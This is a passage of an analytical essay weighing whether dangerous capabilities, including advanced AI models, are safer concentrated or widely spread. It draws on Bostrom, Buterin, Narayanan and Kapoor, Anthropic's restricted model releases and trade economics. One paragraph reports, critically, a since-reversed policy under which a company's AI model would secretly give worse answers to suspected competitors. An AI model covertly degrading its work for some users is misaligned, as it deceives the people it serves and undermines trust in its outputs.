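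Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against AI misuse outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Someone who wants to break into a company by email might use an AI model to read employees' social media profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is harmful alone, and a request to write the email can look the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud. A model strict enough to prevent the attack would also refuse a great deal of honest work. For biological weapons, the equivalent places for defences are the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

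Several weak defences can withstand a breakdown better than one strong defence. Suppose an attack must pass four defences, each of which independently stops half of all attempts. About 6% of attacks (0.5⁴) succeed. A single checkpoint that stops 90% of attempts is only slightly worse, letting 10% through. But if one of the four defences breaks down, 12.5% of attacks succeed, whereas all of them succeed if the single checkpoint breaks down, as it would if a thief leaked a restricted model.

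However, nothing in the calculation prevents a society from using both. Adding the checkpoint to the four defences would reduce successful attacks to about 0.6%. To reject non-proliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that it weakens the other defences, and they give several reasons:

- With fewer suppliers, many applications would share one model's flaws, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
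- Defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could still build.
- Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.
- Governments would neglect the defences further along.

They returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them.

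Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, and it was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay the spread of capabilities by only a few months, and a longer delay would require ever stricter controls on publishing and research.

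Nielsen's notes contain a possible counterexample. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, and the United States has pressed it to limit sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan accept controls on chip exports as a modest measure, but doubt that they keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. The two views are compatible, because a chip shortage can hinder the training of new models but does not remove models that people have already downloaded.

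Their alternative is a long list of measures. Some protect society in general, such as support for a free press. Others build the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules for AI developers and more technical expertise in government. A further group would help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. In 2026 they added more specific proposals:

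- AI-assisted attack tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses
- rewards for people who find and report software flaws, including flaws outside the technology industry
- better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking of dangerous materials
- trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find gaps in the controls

Few of these measures put a capability in more hands, and some require central coordination, which is why the authors worry about weak government. For example, if 49 of 50 DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can go to the fiftieth. Screening therefore works well only if nearly every supplier takes part, which probably requires a law. Air filters, by contrast, protect in proportion to how many buildings have them.

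The remaining measures do spread capabilities, and include open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice suits regulators much better than open models, because a government can merge regulators again but nobody can take back a released model.

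### The hazard of a single guardian

A guardian powerful enough to stop every attacker could also stop every opponent, so it could be dangerous even if it did its job perfectly. Buterin cites a Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even despotic empires used to have places where their subjects had some freedom, because rulers were far away and could not watch everyone. Modern transport has made distance less of an obstacle, and Buterin fears that AI will let rulers watch everyone at once. A ruler with robot soldiers would also no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an order.

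This argument applies even if the guardian means well. An AI that faithfully obeys its owner still concentrates power in that owner, who may later be replaced, deceived or robbed. Marcus Aurelius was a capable Roman emperor, but when he died in 180 AD his power passed to his son Commodus, who was more interested in gladiatorial combat than in governing. A central authority can also do harm through honest mistakes. Buterin blames the World Health Organization for failing for years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, a mistake that mattered more because so many others relied on the organization.

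In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects most to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own to make, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He proposes a research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work on the most advanced AI, though he concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets.

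The dispute sharpened in late 2026. Dobler reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) that Buterin thought trying to slow AI was hopeless, and feared that AI safety would lead to dominance by a few unless someone offered an alternative. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he then rejected "Plan C", a strategy in which a supposedly safe company seeks a decisive lead over its rivals, and argued for open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

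Under a more moderate version of the argument, people may concentrate power if they have a realistic plan for protecting it from corruption, theft and bad successors. George Washington's decision to leave office after two terms strengthened a system that did not depend on his character. Some problems need central control. Twenty companies that share a lake may each pollute it until the fish die, while a single owner would have a reason to keep it clean.

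Fragmentation can also make people easier to conquer. Spanish invaders in the Americas exploited conflicts among the peoples there, and a united opponent might have resisted them better. The argument from power therefore favours many groups that can cooperate against a common threat over many isolated ones.

Spreading power among many groups prevents domination only when sharing divides the power, as it does with money or votes. If ten cities split a treasury, each gets a tenth of the money, but if they share the recipe for a pathogen, each has the whole recipe. Sharing knowledge is therefore safe only when it protects people much more than it helps anyone attack them. Bostrom doubts that this will always be so, which is why he is willing to consider far more central control than Buterin would accept.

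## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. This is partly because of treaties and partly because the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb is very hard to make. The best-known case for central control, made in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is based on what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make.

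### A world with easy nukes

In Bostrom's thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds a way to set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but his colleagues will stop publishing related work only if he explains why, and his explanation spreads the secret.

Suppose he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics. Physicists who have lost their jobs wonder what the secret is, and some work it out. One of them shows off by telling a friend, or publishes it in protest, or a scientist abroad makes the same discovery. The government then tries to seize the materials. No modern society can do without metal, so the government bans glass and confiscates batteries, but broken glass is everywhere and some people have hidden their batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people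 who are merely curious destroy many cities.

In the optimistic version of Bostrom's scenario of easily made nuclear bombs, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the danger returns once someone relearns how to make sheet glass.

The people in this story are no worse than real people, and only the difficulty of making a bomb has changed. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition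 has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives. Many act for money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

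Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easy nukes are one of four kinds of vulnerability he describes. The table's last column covers whether keeping the capability in few hands would help.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Would fewer holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with extreme motives, among the many who have the means | Yes, a great deal |
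| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that destroys the enemy's arsenal, so that whoever strikes first survives | States that fear a rival will strike first | Not much, because two holders are enough for a war |
| Type 2b | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Huge numbers of ordinary people, each doing slight harm | Only if most people gave up everyday things such as driving |
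| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people who are unlucky | Not much, because one experiment is enough |

The case for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability. A technology can create one by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have sought nuclear and biological weapons.

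### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose that each of *n* holders misuses a capability with probability *p* in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that every holder refrains is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

P(someone misuses it) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, ten holders give a yearly risk of about 1%, a hundred give about 9.5%, and a thousand give about 63%. The calculation is the same as for Manheim's system that works only if every part works, except that here every holder has to behave.

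Extra years add to the risk just as extra holders do. Ten holders who keep the capability for a century run the same 63% risk as a thousand holders who keep it for a year. Concentration therefore mostly gains time, which is valuable if someone uses it to develop a defence or make misuse less likely.

Many capabilities are both useful and dangerous, so the risk of misuse must be weighed against the risk of losing them. In the earlier example of a shock, going from one holder to four cut the chance of total loss from 10% to 0.01%. If *p*, each holder's yearly chance of misuse, is 0.1%, the same step raises the overall yearly risk of misuse from 0.1% to 0.4%. Going from four holders to a thousand eliminates the tiny remaining risk of loss but raises the risk of misuse to 63%. On these numbers, a few holders are better than either one or very many.

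A count of who holds a dangerous capability should include everyone who can use it alone, and they may far outnumber the states or companies that have it. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who reported that for part of the Cold War the authority to launch nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

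An alternative to having few holders is joint control, such as requiring two people for every use. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to misuse the capability in a given year, the chance that both members of a pair would is one in a million, and a thousand pairs would create a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because plotters recruit one another within a group, and one spectacular attack may give other groups the idea.

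### When every holder means well

A capability can cause harm even if all its holders want to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. Under this "unilateralist's curse", the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can act alone.

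Suppose five laboratories have each found a way to make a flu virus spread more easily, and each considers publishing the method to help vaccine research. Publishing would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, where zero is break-even. The laboratories estimate the value at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. Their average estimate is −0.98, which is almost exactly right. But the fifth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive, so the method becomes public even though the other four hold back.

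In the general model, each holder's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, each holder wrongly favours a harmful action with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the misuse formula then gives the chance that at least one of them acts. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, then *p* is about 16%. The chance of a harmful action is about 50% with four holders, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

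One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is a better argument for joint decisions than for fewer holders. If the five laboratories always followed a majority vote, they would wrongly publish only about 3% of the time, compared with 58% when each decides alone. Similarly, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists jointly agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They did this without giving up their skills or laboratories. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

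Holders who cannot talk to one another can still correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Each should consider what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the action. In one version of the model, a lone holder should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four. Under the general rule, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias.

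The bias reverses when any member can block an action. If all five laboratories had to consent before anyone published, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would suppress too many useful results. This drawback of joint control grows with the number of people who must agree.

The paper also raises the objection to its own principle that much historical progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought that doing so was wrong. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession.

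Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that scholars in the past were probably too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse pushed them towards a better balance. Modern science, they argue, instead rewards whoever publishes first. This is plausible, but they don't count good and bad unilateral acts. The principle of conformity is most persuasive for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a recipe for a weapon.

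### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Reduce the variety of people's motives.
3. Give states extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He rejects a general halt to technology, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours holding back a few especially dangerous lines of work. For example, enriching uranium with lasers might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also make bombs easier to build.

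Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. He roughly estimates that halving the number of people who would use a weapon of mass destruction would cut the Type 1 risk, that such people devastate civilisation, by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one such person or thousands to do this, and the halving helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If that number could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the halving has about a 7.5% chance of helping.

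Under the misuse formula, halving the number of holders cuts the yearly risk by a large amount only when *p* is in the sensitive range. Going from a thousand holders to five hundred cuts the risk from 63% to 39% if *p* is 0.1%, but only from almost 100% to about 99% if *p* is 1%, and from 1% to 0.5% if *p* is 0.001%. When *p* is this uncertain, a policy of restricting access has to reduce the number of holders a great deal to help much.

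Most of Bostrom's hopes therefore rest on policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would also be necessary, because if one country refused to monitor its citizens, someone there could release a germ that killed people everywhere. Domestic surveillance also does little to stop states from attacking each other, and may make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

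Bostrom argues that the Panopticon would have to exist before anyone needed it, because it would take many years to build and a government might have only days or hours to respond to a threat. For example, a biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could turn it into a weapon. Bostrom suggests that states might build the Panopticon and leave most of it switched off.

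Bostrom has serious reservations about both surveillance and global governance. A world government would be a single point of failure, because an extreme ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system could operate, but leaves open whether this would work in practice. He also declines to say whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to favour them, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

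His practical suggestions are much milder. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and require licences for amateur biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that many people could use DNA synthesis without having their own machines.

### The position applied to AI

Supporters of restriction have applied similar ideas to AI models, which could help people find software flaws or design pathogens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the fullest statement of the position. They fear that widely available AI "hackers and virologists" would make it easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They recommend that governments:

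- require licences for exports of advanced AI chips
- help protect the weights of powerful models, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- prevent the public release of weights for models with expert skill in virology

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a developer can never recall weights it has published. But they do not want one state to monopolise advanced AI, and they reject traditional licensing of models. They expect rival powers to threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and so deter one another from seeking dominance. In Bostrom's terms, they would keep the capability from the many actors who create a Type 1 vulnerability, and rely on deterrence to manage the Type 2a vulnerability that remains between states.

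In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Instead, *Project Glasswing* gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

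Anthropic said it aimed to release such models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It began to do so two months later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still uses this arrangement. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos. Like Bostrom's DNA suppliers, Anthropic sells a service to many people and keeps the means of providing it. This avoids much of the conflict between allowing wide use and keeping capabilities in few hands, as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights.

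Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands also makes every user dependent on the supplier and the supplier's government. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company disabled both models for all its customers, so defenders lost access along with any attackers.

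The suspension lasted nearly three weeks (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models, but kept the option of reimposing them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI, so an attempt to restrict a capability gave others a reason to build it.

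American officials have strongly defended restricting access to AI models. Sobhan reports that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman said the process was not ideal. A presidential order also created a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. These measures mostly delay access or limit who gets it, and are far less extensive than the surveillance Bostrom describes.

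### Accidents, enforcers and permanent mistakes

Manheim replies that two of Bostrom's four remedies would do nothing about accidental fragility. Nobody at the Richmond waterworks wanted to cut off the city's water, so neither kinder motives nor closer policing would have prevented the failure. Manheim accepts that restricting technology and strengthening global governance could plausibly reduce both fragility and deliberate misuse, and he thinks both hypotheses may be true. Manheim therefore identifies limits to Bostrom's proposals without refuting them. Concentrating capabilities to prevent misuse may also create the single points of failure that Manheim fears.

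Another reply is that the enforcer may become the greatest risk, for the reasons Buterin and others give against a single guardian. Under the misuse formula, a guardian with a 1% yearly chance of abusing its power poses about the same risk of misuse as ten holders with a 0.1% chance each. The guardian's abuse could also do more harm, because nobody else could stop it. Concentration is therefore safer only if the guardian is much more trustworthy than the people it restrains, or if others can still remove it.

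In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that non-proliferation makes any shock more sudden. If a model's weights leaked after years of secrecy, the number of holders could jump from one to thousands overnight, and most institutions would have no experience of defending against it. Gradual spread would have given them time to adapt.

This objection is strongest when defenders waste the period of restriction. Project Glasswing was meant to use that period to repair software, which should make a later leak less harmful. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments may neglect such work because restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than demands on society at large, and because resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which is slow in the American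 federal government. They warn that governments that fail to invest in resilience may have to resort to more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

Both sides fear mistakes that nobody can undo. Hendrycks and colleagues fear the release of a dangerous model, while Bostrom concedes that a bad world government might last forever. Waiting seems cautious because people can share a secret later but cannot take it back, though they can share it later only if those who hold it remain willing. Anthropic had a reason to release a safeguarded version of its model, because it earns money from customers. A government with the only effective surveillance system would have much less reason to give it up.

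## The case that trade and specialisation already protect us

Manheim, Buterin and Bostrom all want people to prepare for disasters deliberately. Many economists reply that ordinary trade already provides much of the protection needed, because countries in trouble can buy from others, and specialisation creates wealth that pays for repairs, research and aid. If so, making each group more self-sufficient could leave it poorer and less safe.

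People who make this case often cite face masks. Countries ran short of them early in the Covid pandemic, mainly because everyone needed them at once. Chinese manufacturers then increased production and supplied much of the world. An article on the economics site VoxEU notes that even a simple mask requires polypropylene fabric and ultrasonic welding machines. A country that wanted to make its own would have to sustain that whole supply chain through years of low demand, and do the same for every other product that a future crisis might require.

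### How trade can steady an economy

*Diversification through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) argues that many shocks hit all of a country's industries together, and that trade helps with these because firms can buy from abroad what domestic suppliers can no longer provide. The paper accepts an older theory's point that trade can also make incomes less stable, because it encourages countries to specialise, and a country that relies on a few industries suffers when one of them has a bad year.

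A simplified calculation shows when this works. Suppose a country's income depends equally on a domestic supplier and a foreign one. The output of each has the same variance, σ², which measures how widely it swings, and ρ is the correlation between them. Then

variance of income = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the two suppliers' outputs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance is half what it would be with the domestic supplier alone. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by only a quarter, and if the outputs always rise and fall together, it doesn't fall at all. A volatile foreign supplier can even increase the variance. If its output swings twice as widely as the domestic supplier's, and independently of it, the country's variance rises by 25%.

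Caselli and colleagues reach the same conditions in a much fuller model, which covers 24 industries in 25 economies from 1972 to 2007. Each year, workers commit to an industry before anyone knows what shocks are coming, and firms then buy from whichever supplier turns out to be cheapest. They ran the model once with the actual fall in trade costs and once with those costs frozen at their 1972 level. With the actual costs, the variance of income was 36% lower on average, but the effect varied widely by country. It was about 80% lower in Spain and 73% lower in Canada, but less than 2% lower in the United States and slightly higher in China.

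They then removed the shocks to particular industries, leaving only those that hit whole countries. Without the industry shocks, trade reduced the variance by 41%, so specialisation must have added back only about 5%. The size of the benefit depends on how much producers are assumed to differ in productivity. Under more extreme assumptions, the average reduction was as small as 23% or as large as 53%.

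Other economists have found the opposite. In *Trade Openness and Volatility*, di Giovanni and Levchenko (2009) studied manufacturing in 61 countries from 1970 to 1999. They estimated that moving from a fairly closed economy to a fairly open one goes with about 17% more variance in output, and that the increase is five times larger in developing countries than in developed ones. More open industries were more volatile, and open countries were more specialised. These effects were partly offset because more open industries were also less tied to the rest of the domestic economy. Much of this work compares industries within the same country, so it could miss a benefit that trade brings to all of them at once. Neither result is conclusive, but poor countries have less reason than rich ones to assume that trade will steady them.

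Caselli and colleagues ended their analysis in 2007 because their model leaves out the causes of the financial crisis. This is a serious gap when applying the model to disasters, because the crisis struck many countries at once. They also found that the benefit of diversification stopped growing after 2000, perhaps because countries' shocks had become more correlated. A technological shock could push this correlation, ρ, close to 1, where trade helps least.

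### Wealth as protection

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought wealth protects people even from dangers nobody has foreseen. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that between 1870 and 1970 people became safer from accidents and disease as countries industrialised and grew richer, except possibly at the highest levels of wealth. In a version published the next year, he cited British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

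Wildavsky's 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, contrasts anticipation, or trying to prevent harm, with resilience, or learning from harm and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky considered resilience better in most cases. Savings, engineers and hospitals help with many kinds of trouble, whereas heavy spending on one danger uses up resources that would have helped with others.

In one example, quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, the book compares two earthquakes. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. The comparison somewhat overstates how much wealth protects people, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city. California also had earthquake building codes, which are a form of anticipation because, although wealth helped pay for stronger buildings, someone first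 had to expect an earthquake and write the rules.

Martin Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* accepts that richer societies are safer on average but doubts that every small increase in wealth makes them safer. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. Katzman thinks anticipating failures works well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and that a general ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. On that view, a society worried about new technologies should spread general capabilities, such as laboratories and repair workshops, more widely than defences against one imagined threat.

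Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already described the main exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that if a small error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, so a society may exhaust itself guarding against dangers that never arrive.

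The worldwide loss of a capability falls within this exception. A wealthy country can buy what others make, and can pay to rebuild an industry if enough people still know how, but it cannot buy antibiotics in the months when nobody is making them.

### What happens when every country turns inward

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tried to measure the cost of self-sufficiency. Its Supply Chain Resilience Review of 2025 draws on a simulation that it first published during the pandemic, described in the OECD's *Global value chains*. Economists used a model of the world economy to compare an "interconnected" world, much like today's, with a "localised" one that differs in three ways:

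- Every country charges a 25% tariff on all imports.
- Every country gives domestic producers outside the service industries subsidies worth 1% of its GDP.
- Firms find it harder to switch between suppliers.

World GDP was 5.5% lower and imports were 18.1% lower in the localised world. Every economy lost GDP, from 1.1% in India to 13.1% in Canada.

The economists then tested how stable GDP was in each world by raising the cost of trade between one region and all the others by 10%, and repeating this for every region. GDP moved by an average of 0.63% in the interconnected world and 1.03% in the localised one. Localisation made GDP less stable in 16 of the 22 economies. The other six, including France and the United States, became slightly more stable, but each lost more than 5% of its GDP.

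If the interconnected world starts with a GDP of 100, an average shock reduces it to about 99.4. The localised world starts at 94.5 and falls to about 93.5, so it is poorer before the shock than the interconnected world is after it. By Wildavsky's reasoning, it would also have less to spend on recovery.

The loss of stability is less surprising than it sounds, because the economists assumed that switching suppliers would be harder in the localised world. One of their reasons was that governments might subsidise only firms that buy domestic parts. But the published averages combine all three changes, so readers cannot tell how much of the instability comes from the tariffs and how much from the assumption about switching. A government that paid for a second antibiotics factory and kept its ports open would be following a very different policy from the one modelled.

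The shocks were also mild and struck one region at a time. A 10% rise in trade costs makes a foreign supplier more expensive but doesn't eliminate it. The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, a chapter of the 2025 review, describes the simulated shocks as uncorrelated between places, an assumption that critics of an interconnected world doubt.

Another exercise in the same chapter modelled losses of production. When a foreign industry cut its output, the effect on the industries it supplied or bought from was usually about a hundredth as large, because firms found substitutes. Domestic shocks did more damage than foreign ones. Both findings support the economists' case. But in a small share of cases, the effect was more than three times the original shock. The model also has only 23 broad industries and leaves out payment systems. The OECD warns that lumping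 raw materials together may make them look easier to replace than they are.

### Choosing too few suppliers

Trade protects a country only if that country can buy elsewhere, and the same chapter has evidence that many countries are narrowing their options. The OECD measures concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the market and adding the squares. Five equal suppliers give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and a single supplier gives 1. The OECD counts a country's imports of a product as "significantly concentrated" if world exports of that product score at least 0.2 and the country's own imports score at least twice as high as world exports do.

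For example, suppose five countries export equal amounts of a chemical. A country that buys 60% of its supply from one of them and 20% from each of two others scores 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, more than twice the 0.2 it could have scored by buying equally from all five.

The average country had 50% more products of this kind in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s. Nearly all of the increase occurred outside the OECD, and the number roughly doubled in India, Brazil and Indonesia. China was the main supplier in 30% of cases, up from 5%. Most products still have many exporters, but 52 of the 4,839 products in the data had only one exporting country in 2017–19.

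These figures weaken the claim that markets already provide enough protection. Each importer has good reasons to choose the cheapest or nearest supplier, and none bears the full loss if that supplier fails and everyone rushes to the others. The unused suppliers can still help in an emergency, but only as far as they have spare capacity or can expand quickly.

At the launch of the review, the OECD's secretary-general still recommended that countries find new sources of supply, such as minerals from Latin America and Africa and medicines from India. Miroudot, in *Resilience versus robustness in global value chains*, argues that self-sufficiency concentrates a country's risk in one place. That is an argument against having a single domestic supplier, and equally for having several independent ones.

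### The fertiliser shortage of 2026

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 tested trade more severely than a 10% rise in costs. The fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026), the strait handles about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a third of its traded urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. Early data showed that exports of natural gas, which factories need to make urea, had fallen by 95%.

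Having several suppliers did not help buyers much if all of them shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. India got about two-thirds of its imported urea from the Gulf. It also made urea at home, but the Gulf supplied half of its imported liquefied natural gas, some of which fed those plants. The National's *Global fertiliser supply at risk amid Strait of Hormuz blockade* (2026) reported that some producers in India and Bangladesh had shut plants or brought forward their annual maintenance. The United States was better protected because it produced more than half of its nitrogen. Domestic production therefore helped in this shock, as long as its inputs did not come through the strait.

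Trade continued, but buying elsewhere became harder and more expensive. The price of urea rose by about 25% in the first two weeks and later reached its highest level since 2022. Some important producers also restricted trade, according to FreshFruitPortal's *WTO highlights agricultural economies most vulnerable to global fertilizer trade shocks* (2026). Export restrictions weaken the economists' argument, because a country may refuse to sell when others most need to buy.

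Even so, the world could still make fertiliser. In September, with the strait still closed, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) described prices and supplies as mixed. Modelling in the OECD's *Agricultural trade and markets* suggests that an oil-price shock raises crop prices moderately and after a delay, with the largest effects in countries that depend heavily on imported fertiliser.

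### Safe countries and a safe world

Most of the economists' evidence is about the safety of individual countries, and an arrangement that makes each country safer can still make a worldwide loss more likely. For example, ten countries might all need antibiotics, and each factory might have an independent 10% chance of failing in a shock. If the countries trade, any one factory can supply all ten.

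| Arrangement | Chance that a given country has no antibiotics | Chance that all ten have none |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has its own factory and none of them trade | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two factories supply everyone | 1% | 1% |
| Four factories supply everyone | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Replacing ten isolated factories with two that export makes each country ten times safer, so every government would have reason to prefer the change. But it also makes a worldwide loss a hundred million times more likely. The OECD's model cannot capture this risk, because it measures how much each economy's output varies while production continues. With four exporting factories, each country is far safer than it would be alone, and a worldwide loss is much less likely than with two.

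That extra safety costs money, because if each of four factories can supply everyone, three-quarters of their capacity is idle in normal times. The cost may be modest for a common drug and enormous for advanced computer chips. But the OECD's figure of 5.5% of GDP comes from putting tariffs on everything, so it is not the cost of distributed preparedness. A society could pay for extra suppliers of a few essential goods and continue to trade freely in the rest.

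GDP is also a poor guide to which goods those are. The chemicals that make a city's water safe are a tiny part of its economy, so their loss could appear in a model as a small dip in output, even though residents would have to boil their water or leave.

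## The case for a few separated reserves

Four full-sized factories for every essential good would be expensive. A cheaper compromise is to leave the world economy as integrated as it is now and keep a few separated groups that could feed people and restart industry after a collapse. These groups would survive the shock, keep essential skills in use and help other survivors rebuild, though they would not supply everyone immediately.

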